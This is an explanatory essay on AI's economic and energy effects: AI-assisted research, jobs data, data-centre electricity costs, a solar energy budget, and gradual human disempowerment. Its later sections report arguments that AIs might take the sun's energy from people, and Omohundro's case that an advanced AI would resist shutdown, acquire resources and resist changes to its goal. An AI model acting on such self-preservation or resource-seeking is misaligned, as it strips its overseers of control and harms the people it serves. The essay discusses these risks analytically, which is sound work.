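In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a breakdown can happen with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. So two people working closely with AI proved a stronger result than OpenAI's 10,000 agents had, although they took about ten weeks longer.

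### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

Anthropic's biology agents did a much smaller search. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins and asked it to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input. The agents found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

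Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a long run of evenly spaced repeats, much like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. An AI agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA during a side investigation, then counted them and searched the literature for anything similar. According to the report, Anthropic's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

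Those scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to a set of short RNA molecules, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those molecules. Nobody knew what the system was for. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that some biologists were angry that Anthropic called this a discovery. They argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

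Credit for this result is disputed. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. Anthropic denies that it learned of the pattern from those conversations.

The mathematicians' agents wrote at least 600 times as many tokens as the biologists' agents used. But Anthropic would not necessarily have learned what the enzyme does by using more tokens, because finding that out requires experiments with living cells.

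### What the successes have in common

In both cases the agents could check much of their own work quickly. A computer can confirm a proof in Lean, although people still have to check that the proven statement is the one they meant. An agent can count DNA repeats and compare them with known systems in minutes. A computer couldn't determine what the enzyme does, and that is still unknown.

Tests also suggest that AIs do much better when their work is easy to check. Agents do well on METR's tasks, which a computer scores, and less well when METR judges the work as a whole. On freelance projects, where even a specially built AI judge accepted far too much of the work, the best model failed about five times out of six. But the models and the skills required also differed. OpenAI's mathematics model was much stronger than any model in the freelance test, and animation requires skills that algebra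 does not. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to easy checking.

In a third case, the AI's work needed a physical check, but a fairly routine one. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Designing them has historically taken engineers months per target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the models had up to 12,500 hours of H100 time over a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running nonstop. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives overall success rates of over 20% across 15 targets, though the rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%.

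Researchers have to make an AI-designed protein and test it in a laboratory to find out whether it binds to its target. Suppose design used to take three months and the laboratory tests take three weeks. Cutting design to two days makes the project about five times faster, but further gains in the AI's speed would add almost nothing. Better designs could still help, because a higher success rate means fewer rounds of testing.

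People also picked problems that suited AI. OpenAI chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after seeing the frictionless case solved, and Anthropic chose a database that agents could read. Companies have more reason to publicise successes than long runs that found nothing. We don't know how many such runs there were, so we can't say how often a week of work by thousands of agents produces a useful result. Whatever that rate is, the mathematical result shows that AI took under four days to solve at least one problem that people had failed to solve for about 90 years, once people had done the preparatory work.

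### What scientists report

Everyday research has changed less. Codreanu and colleagues' *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, a scientist who put those seven hours back into the same work would get about 20% more done.

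People can misjudge how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect in 2026. But the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to treat the seven hours with some caution.

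In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of ideas waiting to be tested had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This fits the argument that slow steps hold fast AIs back.

But research as a whole can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test nine of them. With AI, it has fifteen ideas and tests eleven. Its backlog now grows four times as fast, yet it tests over 20% more ideas. If AI also helps it choose the best eleven, the gain is larger. The survey shows where scientists now feel the delay but doesn't measure how much faster their fields are moving.

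### Persistence

Running continuously is an advantage, even without much skill, in work where each attempt takes few resources and one success is enough. Computer break-ins are the clearest current example. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

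Persistence can matter so much because small chances add up. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success, someone who gives up after 50 attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, while an agent that makes 5,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. But this assumes that every attempt has some chance. If the organisation has closed the gap that the attacks rely on, no number of attempts will succeed, which is probably why ordinary precautions still work so well against attackers that work continuously.

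Even failed cyberattacks take up people's time, and successful ones take up much more. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the earlier rate, if not more, and many of the breaches probably involved AI. An office staffed to handle 200 reports a month would build up a three-month backlog in two weeks.

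Other institutions could face the same problem without anyone breaking the law. A planning office can read every objection partly because writing one takes a person an evening. If an agent can write a thousand different objections overnight, it can overwhelm the officials without being cleverer than they are, and the office has to find a quicker way to read objections or limit who can object.

### Jobs, productivity and pay in late 2026

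National statistics should eventually show it if AI workers are replacing people on a large scale, but so far they show little sign of this. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that American unemployment was low, at 4.0%, in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom employers nationwide lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The count is unreliable. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales, and the count leaves out companies that simply stop hiring junior staff.

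Building AI also creates work. Goldman estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. A laid-off customer-service worker may not be able to take one of those jobs, and the jobs will last only as long as companies keep building. For now they help keep total employment up, which makes it a poor guide to what will happen once the data centres are finished.

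Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI could still have made a real contribution that is too small to distinguish in these figures. If one worker in ten has become 20% more productive over three years, as the scientists' answers would imply, national productivity would be 2% higher in total, or about 0.7% a year. It often rises or falls by more than that for other reasons.

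Employees' share of income, 49.6% in the third quarter, can fall for several reasons, though it is the figure that looks most like a sign of machines displacing people. With output per hour up about 2% and pay after inflation roughly flat, the share would drop by about one percentage point in a year, whatever was holding pay back. Lower pay for people competing with AI could be part of the cause. So could inflation that wages haven't caught up with, or high profits at companies selling chips and computing during the building boom.

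These figures don't yet show which of the five positions is right, because all five allow for similar results in 2026. People who expect AIs to outpace workers can say that a model that fails most freelance projects isn't ready to replace many people, but that this will soon change, given a sixfold improvement in under a year. People who expect slow steps to dominate would also predict small effects now, and for decades to come. Smith's argument from scarce compute also fits low unemployment.

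In the pessimistic wage models of Hanson and of Korinek and Suh, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so a good labour market now is weak evidence against a bad one later. The fall in labour's share of income fits the expectation that people will live from property, but it doesn't show whether governments will give enough to those who own little.

### Studies that try to isolate AI's effect

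To estimate AI's effect on jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to compare workers more exposed to AI with similar workers less exposed to it. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the result. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

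A change of that kind could easily go unnoticed in the national unemployment rate. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the sample that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) used to follow these trends. Even if all of them had been in exposed occupations, a 13% fall in their employment would have removed less than 1% of total jobs, and some of those people would have found other work.

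The lab also distinguishes between using AI to do a task and using it to help a person do the task. Employment trends across occupations correlate with the first kind of use but not the second. This is consistent with AI replacing some workers and assisting others, but it could have other causes. For example, technology companies, which employ many of the people who use AI most, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. As of May 2026, seven of the lab's twelve indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy showed no evidence of it.

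Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found much smaller effects in Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average and had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. Denmark may differ from the United States, and an average over all workers could hide losses among the youngest. The records also end in 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot and employers had barely begun to use agents that could work through the night on their own.

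## Who gets the energy

AI has had little measurable effect on most people's pay so far, but the data centres that run it already compete with households for electricity. Who gets the electricity depends on how much each side needs and how much it can afford to pay.

### What a person and an AI worker use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Modern life takes far more, because it includes heating, transport and factories. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2,400 per person, and the average American uses about 9,000.

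AI companies rarely publish how much power one AI worker draws, but it can be roughly estimated from other figures. The International Energy Agency (2026), which advises governments, reports that factories make enough high-bandwidth memory each year for at most 25 billion watts of AI servers, or up to 75 billion watts from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye estimated that the memory shipped in those three years could run 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models, which works out to 440 to 2,300 watts per agent. Cooling and other overheads add 10% to 20% in an efficient data centre, bringing the total to roughly 500 to 2,700 watts. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same servers could run 1.9 billion agents at about 45 watts each, including overheads.

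Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI offers a check. An H100 chip needs about 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 480,000 that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 drew about 670 million watts. If those chips did the work of 7 million people, they used about 100 watts per person's work. But Epoch's range for the number of people was so wide that the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 1,700 watts.

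| | Average power |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts |
| One running agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 45 watts |
| Human body | 100 watts |
| One running agent, best models | 500 to 2,700 watts |
| Everything the average person in the world uses | 2,400 watts |
| Everything the average American uses | 9,000 watts |

An agent running one of the best models uses 25 to 135 times as much power as the brain's 20 watts, which suggests how much more efficient AI hardware could become. The whole body uses 100 watts, which a person must get from food to survive. A modern way of life uses thousands of watts per person, and this figure matters more for today's disputes, which are about heating and electricity bills rather than hunger.

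Replacing a worker with an AI would save no energy, so these figures are not estimates of savings. A translator who loses her job to an AI still eats and heats her home, so the AI's energy use adds to hers.

Whether an employer prefers the AI depends on cost rather than energy use. The IEA puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, that is about $9,000 per kilowatt each year, plus about $700 for electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An agent that draws 500 to 2,700 watts therefore costs 55 cents to $3 an hour to run. The person in the earlier example needed $20 a day to live, or about $4 per hour worked at typical American hours. On these rough figures, keeping an AI worker running may already cost less than keeping a person alive for the same hours of work, though not yet for the same results.

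AI companies can outbid almost anyone for power because electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI data centre. If the price of electricity doubled, that cost would rise by about 7%, while a household would have to pay twice as much for its electricity or use less.

### How much electricity data centres take

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the figure for 2025 at 485. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres took about 1.7%. Data centres built mainly for AI used about a third of that share. The rest ran ordinary websites, video streaming and company records.

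The forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 has changed little despite a boom in investment. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 terawatt-hours, just under 3% of the world's electricity. A year later the agency raised this to 950, and in November 2026 to roughly 1,000, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported. The agency expects shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections to slow the most ambitious plans. Using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year means drawing 114 billion watts on average, about 0.6% of all the energy people use today.

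Fossil fuels will supply much of the electricity for data centres. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that gas will generate about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewable sources are expected to supply around 70%.

Chatbots account for very little of this demand. Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. The IEA calculated that 10 billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, even at a generous 1 watt-hour each. But it estimated that an AI agent using reasoning takes about 50 watt-hours to complete a task of four to six steps. Ten billion such tasks a day would use more than 180 terawatt-hours a year, more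 than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The 50 watt-hour figure comes from a standard test of a freely available model, so a well-tuned commercial system could use much less.

For now, companies bid for this electricity to serve human customers. When an agent books a flight or fixes a program, a person or a firm run by people has asked for it. The link between electricity use and human requests could weaken, since agents can keep running while nobody is waiting for an answer.

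Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but 20% to 30% in some of the regions where they cluster. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect 230 billion watts of new demand, compared with the state's record demand of 85 billion. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places at once or fail to find the money. But the grid operator has to plan without knowing which ones will be. A developer can build a data centre in two or three years but can wait five to ten for a grid connection.

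### Whether data centres raise household bills

New demand affects bills in two opposite ways. Suppose a grid sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its plants and wires cost $100 million a year, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and fuel costs another 4 cents, so customers pay 14 cents. A data centre then buys an extra 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. The grid has to run less efficient plants, which raises fuel costs to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the data centre also helps to pay for the plants and wires, so their cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Everyone now pays 13 cents.

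If the grid has no spare capacity, supplying the data centre requires new plants and wires. Suppose these cost an extra $50 million a year. Fixed costs then rise to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone pays 17 cents. The same data centre can therefore lower or raise bills, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that the first effect was stronger in the United States from 2015 to 2024. They estimated that each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity rates by about 0.4%. The average household lived in a state where capacity had grown 160% since 2019, and they calculate that this growth made its rates 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

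Data-centre developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make it look as if data centres lower prices. To get around this, Watten and colleagues compared states by the length of interstate highway planned for each in 1947. The plan helps predict where data centres went, perhaps because fibre-optic cables often follow highways, and it was not based on electricity prices in 2024. Highways could still affect prices in other ways, for example by attracting factories that share the cost of the grid, though the researchers adjusted for each state's population and economic output. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

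Their result may not apply to the next few years, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse it. Developers added 21 billion watts of data-centre capacity nationwide in those ten years, and have announced another 39 billion watts in Texas alone by 2030. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the effects of that Texas expansion.

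In that model, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October. A family that uses 1,500 kilowatt-hours in a hot month would pay about $25 more. About a third of the increase pays for new transmission lines, and the rest comes from higher wholesale prices. The most expensive plant that has to run sets the wholesale price for everyone. If a plant that charges $60 has to start up to supply a data centre, customers who were paying $30 pay $60 too.

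Planners and regulators could change the result considerably. If companies built gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents. If data centres escaped the charges for transmission, it would rise to 1.87 cents. Cancelling three quarters of the planned demand would prevent only 40% of the rise in wholesale prices.

### The dispute over capacity prices

The clearest sign of strain is in the market run by PJM, a grid operator that serves 66 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. In the July 2026 auction, prices reached the legal maximum and PJM still fell further short of its reserve target, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

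PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centres, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). If each auction covers a year, the data centres' share of the four-auction total is almost $120 a year for each resident, though businesses pay part of it. In New Jersey, regulators warned in 2025 that bills could rise by up to 20%, and CBS News' *The AI revolution is likely to drive up your electricity bill* named data centres as a key driver.

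Another of the monitor's figures makes data centres' role look smaller. Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs for 2026 had reached $56.7 billion by August, up 46%, and that data centres made up 9% of them. That share is about $5 billion, while total costs rose by about $18 billion. If the 9% captures data centres' full effect, other causes explain most of the increase.

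Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how many power plants it needs, and estimated that errors in the model will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 each. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI and energy industries, so its customers may welcome this conclusion.

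Both sides could be right. Suppose PJM's rules make it buy 10% more capacity than it needs. While capacity is plentiful, the extra 10% costs little. Once data centres have used up the spare capacity, few plants are left to supply that extra 10%, and the price rises sharply. The rise would not have happened without the data centres, but it would have been much smaller under better rules.

PJM also has to pay in advance for capacity to meet demand that may never arrive. In November 2026, the market monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They said customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 billion watts by 2038 and wants to hold a separate auction to cover the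 shortfall. The plan relies on the states to stop companies from shifting the cost to households (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect households from higher bills.

### Voting instead of bidding

Towns can block data centres even though households can't outbid them for power. In November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in 10 American states, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Betz added land use and a wish for local control (*Data centers were on the ballot,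 and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026).

A town that bans data centres may not protect its residents' electricity bills. If the developer builds 50 miles away on the same grid, residents pay the same wholesale price as if the data centre were in their town, but another community collects the property tax. To keep their bills down, voters would need rules for the whole grid, such as a requirement that data centres provide their own power plants. Local bans do add delays and risk for developers. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, according to the IEA.

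### Memory, land and water

AI companies have outbid other buyers more clearly for memory chips than for electricity. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips needs three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so factories that switch to it make far less memory for phones and laptops. Manufacturers can expand supply, but a new factory takes about two years to bring into operation, and the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

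Data centres need little land. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households at their peak. Power plants can take up much more land. A solar farm in a sunny place produces about 100 kilowatts per hectare, averaged over day and night. Supplying all the world's data centres in 2030 with solar farms like this would take about 1.1 million hectares, an area the size of Qatar and less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. Some data centres also evaporate water to cool their chips, which matters far more in a dry valley than beside a large river.

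### Shulman's energy budget

If AI workers multiplied as the pessimistic models assume, they would need far more energy than this. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman calculated how much the sun could supply. People use about 10^13 watts, and about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of that would provide at least 10^16 watts, or about a million watts per person.

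A million watts per person would run 50,000 AIs if engineers could make AI as efficient as a brain, or 10,000 robots that each used as much power as a human body. At the 500 to 2,700 watts that today's best models need, it would run about 370 to 2,000 agents.

Humanity's energy use equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the earth, so it could rise about a thousandfold before it reached 10%.

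However, most of that sunlight falls on the sea or on places that people use. After accounting for night, clouds and the atmosphere, an average square metre of the earth's surface gets about 185 watts. Panels that convert 20% of it would have to cover about half the planet, or nearly twice its land area, to produce 10^16 watts. Shulman assumed very efficient panels, but even panels that convert 40% would need an area almost as large as all the continents combined.

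### Farmland and heat

A hectare of wheat that feeds thirty people provides about 3,000 watts of food energy. The same hectare covered with solar panels would produce about 100,000 watts of electricity, enough to run 37 to 200 of today's best AI agents, or 5,000 agents as efficient as a human brain. A solar company could therefore often outbid a farmer for the land.

Solar power from deserts could delay this competition for a while. At 100 kilowatts per hectare, the Sahara alone could produce more than four times as much energy as the world now uses. But if energy use grew 30% a year, it would exceed that amount within about six years.

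Heat could become a problem even if nobody touched the farmland. Nearly all the energy that a computer uses ends up as heat, which the earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts from the sun. Producing another 10^16 watts from nuclear fusion, for example, would add about 8%. The heat that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the earth would have to become about 2% hotter on the absolute scale to get rid of the extra heat. That is about 5°C, before counting effects such as melting ice that would make the warming worse. By the same calculation, the heat from all the energy that people use today warms the planet by only about 0.01°C. (Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has a far larger effect.)

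Solar power adds less heat, because sunlight warms the ground anyway. But a bright desert reflects about a third of the sunlight, while dark panels reflect less than a tenth. For every 100 units of sunlight, the panels and the computers they power would release at least 90 units of heat, compared with about 67 absorbed by bare sand. If the panels turned 20 of the 100 units into electricity, they would add more heat (at least 23 units or so) than they produced in power. Panels on dark ocean would add much less.

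Total energy use would reach 10^16 watts in about 210 years if it grew 3% a year, and in about 24 years if it grew 30% a year. Owning land or shares would not protect people from the resulting heat, because nobody owns the earth's capacity to radiate heat and AIs' owners would not have to pay for using it up. Governments would have to limit total energy use, much as some now limit carbon emissions.

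### Moving computers into space

Shulman expected this limit to push computing off the planet. The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy as the earth receives. AIs could design drugs on computers in orbit and send the results to earth. Sending them would take very little energy compared with designing the drugs.

A data centre in orbit would not need land, and in the right orbit its panels would be in sunlight nearly all the time. But sunlight in space carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a data centre that used a billion watts would need about three square kilometres of panels at 25% efficiency. It would also need roughly one square kilometre of radiators at room temperature, because there would be no air or water to carry its heat away. Companies would have to launch all of this equipment from the earth, at least until they could build factories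 in space.

People on Earth would benefit only if computing in space became cheaper than computing on the ground. If power in orbit cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and power from a converted wheat field cost 5 cents, AIs' owners would keep buying fields. They would stop once the price of land, or a tax on waste heat, pushed the cost of ground power above 20 cents. Access to space therefore limits what owners would pay for land, but that limit could still be far above what farmers can afford.

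### Whether AIs would leave people some sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in 2024 that the abundance of energy in the solar system would not by itself lead AIs to leave people the little they need. The earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sun's output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a billionaire that rich doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. An AI that always had a use for more energy would keep building solar panels around the sun until they blocked the earth's sunlight, unless it had some reason to leave a gap.

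The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given the usual reply, that even an extremely weak reason to spare people could be enough. Suppose an AI would give up one billionth of everything it could have to keep people alive. Leaving the earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than half a billionth, so the AI would do it. Billionaires refuse most requests for $77, but few would destroy an inhabited town to save that amount. AIs that learn from human writing might pick up at least this much concern for people.

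Yudkowsky's side can answer that an AI might have no concern for people at all, in which case it wouldn't give up even the smallest amount of resources to spare them. It might also care about something close to people but not quite the same. An AI with a slight taste for human conversation could satisfy it by building minds it found more entertaining than people, and then it would have no use for people. Nobody yet knows how to check what a highly capable AI would want in such a situation, so from the small amount of resources needed to spare people, we can infer only how little concern would be enough.

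Leaving a gap in the panels might not be enough either. Panels around the sun would absorb sunlight and give it off as heat in every direction, including towards the earth. AIs that wanted people to survive would have to direct that heat elsewhere. They would give up more energy by doing so, though the total would probably still be a tiny fraction of the sun's output.

Before AIs could expand into space, they would have to give up a much larger share of their resources to protect people. Suppose they could produce 10^16 watts on the earth, all of which became extra heat. Keeping the direct warming to 1°C would limit them to about 2 × 10^15 watts, so they would have to give up four fifths of their power. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not accept that limit. During this period, people would have to rely on AIs that cared about them a great deal,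 or be able to enforce the limit themselves.

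## Whether influence would pass from people to AIs

People could enforce a limit on AIs' energy use only if governments and companies still did what people wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over these institutions, even if no AI ever rebelled or disobeyed an instruction.

### Why institutions serve people

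Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people mainly because they need people, and less because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies mostly produce what people will pay for, and most people can pay because they work. If AIs did the work, the money would go to whoever owned or ran the AIs, and companies would produce more for those buyers. People might still get richer while losing their say over what the economy makes, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer get what they need, because land, energy and factories would earn more serving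 AIs. The process could start early, because once a job looks likely to disappear, students stop training for it and employers stop teaching it, which makes people easier to replace.

Governments depend on workers for most of their revenue, so they gain from schools and hospitals that make those workers more productive. They also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An army of AI-controlled weapons might not refuse. AIs could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to understand without another AI's help.

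The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, a belief could spread only through people, so one that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AIs that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example that has done little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour even in models from other companies.

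Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another would move the problem without solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. A minister who wanted to silence critics could threaten to stop their payments, and the critics would have nothing comparable to withhold.

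### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that affects many countries that depend on oil or minerals. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and she later pays $400,000 in taxes. The government profits from her schooling even if no minister cares about her. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, her schooling would bring in almost nothing, and the government would need some other reason to pay for it.

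Oil-dependent countries have developed very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers choose policies according to what they believe threatens their hold on power.

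If that explanation is right, people in an automated state may fare badly, because AI surveillance and AI-controlled police could remove the threats that push a ruler to share. Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund. The institutions a country has before the money arrives may therefore matter a great deal.

AI also differs from oil in that an oil field keeps much of its value if the owner does nothing, whereas an AI company that stops investing soon falls behind. Its owners might have to spend most of their earnings on staying ahead. That would make them less like idle oil princes, but it would not obviously leave more for anyone else.

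### Whether voters, owners and advisers could keep control

Retired people are a good counterexample to the claim that governments look after only those they need. They do little paid work and would make poor soldiers, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies, partly because pensioners vote. Democracy doesn't always require an army of citizens either. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and is still a democracy.

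However, pensioners live in countries where other people still work. Their children pay taxes and staff the police, and most workers expect to retire one day. If everybody retired at once, no voters would have work or taxes to withhold. So the example shows that votes can help protect a minority who don't work, but not that votes alone would protect everyone.

Another objection is that influence would pass to the AIs' owners, not to the AIs. A company can switch off an AI manager more easily than it can dismiss a human one. This objection is convincing as long as the owners understand what their AIs are doing and competition doesn't push them into letting AIs act without human approval. But even if the owners kept control, most people could still lose influence, because they own few shares or none.

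People could also get help from AIs. Few citizens read a 900-page budget, but an AI adviser that served its user's interests could read every one, point out who gains from each clause and draft an objection. Citizens might then scrutinize officials and companies much more closely. This is probably the best reason to doubt that people would lose influence without noticing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AIs could all follow their instructions while society still drifted away from what people want. Suppose ten rival firms each ask an honest AI adviser whether to replace their staff. Each adviser correctly answers that the firm will lose money if it keeps its staff while the others replace theirs. All ten replace their staff, then lose customers who used to live on those wages. Honest advice alone doesn't prevent this, but it could help the firms or their workers see the problem in time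 to ask for a law. Much then depends on whether people can still get laws passed.

Even a well-meaning AI adviser may represent its user badly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. A copy can consider unlimited candidates but gets its owner's character slightly wrong. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. Political opinions also have many dimensions, so a citizen who let an AI vote or negotiate for her could lose more than she gained. She would lose less if she used it only to find and explain the options.

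### Why AIs might seek influence themselves

None of this requires an AI to want anything. Korinek and Stiglitz borrowed their argument about self-preservation and resources from Stephen Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) illustrates it with a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. It would play better with more computing power, so it also has a reason to seek that and the money to buy it. It would resist any change to its goal, because it would win fewer games if it had a different one. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them.

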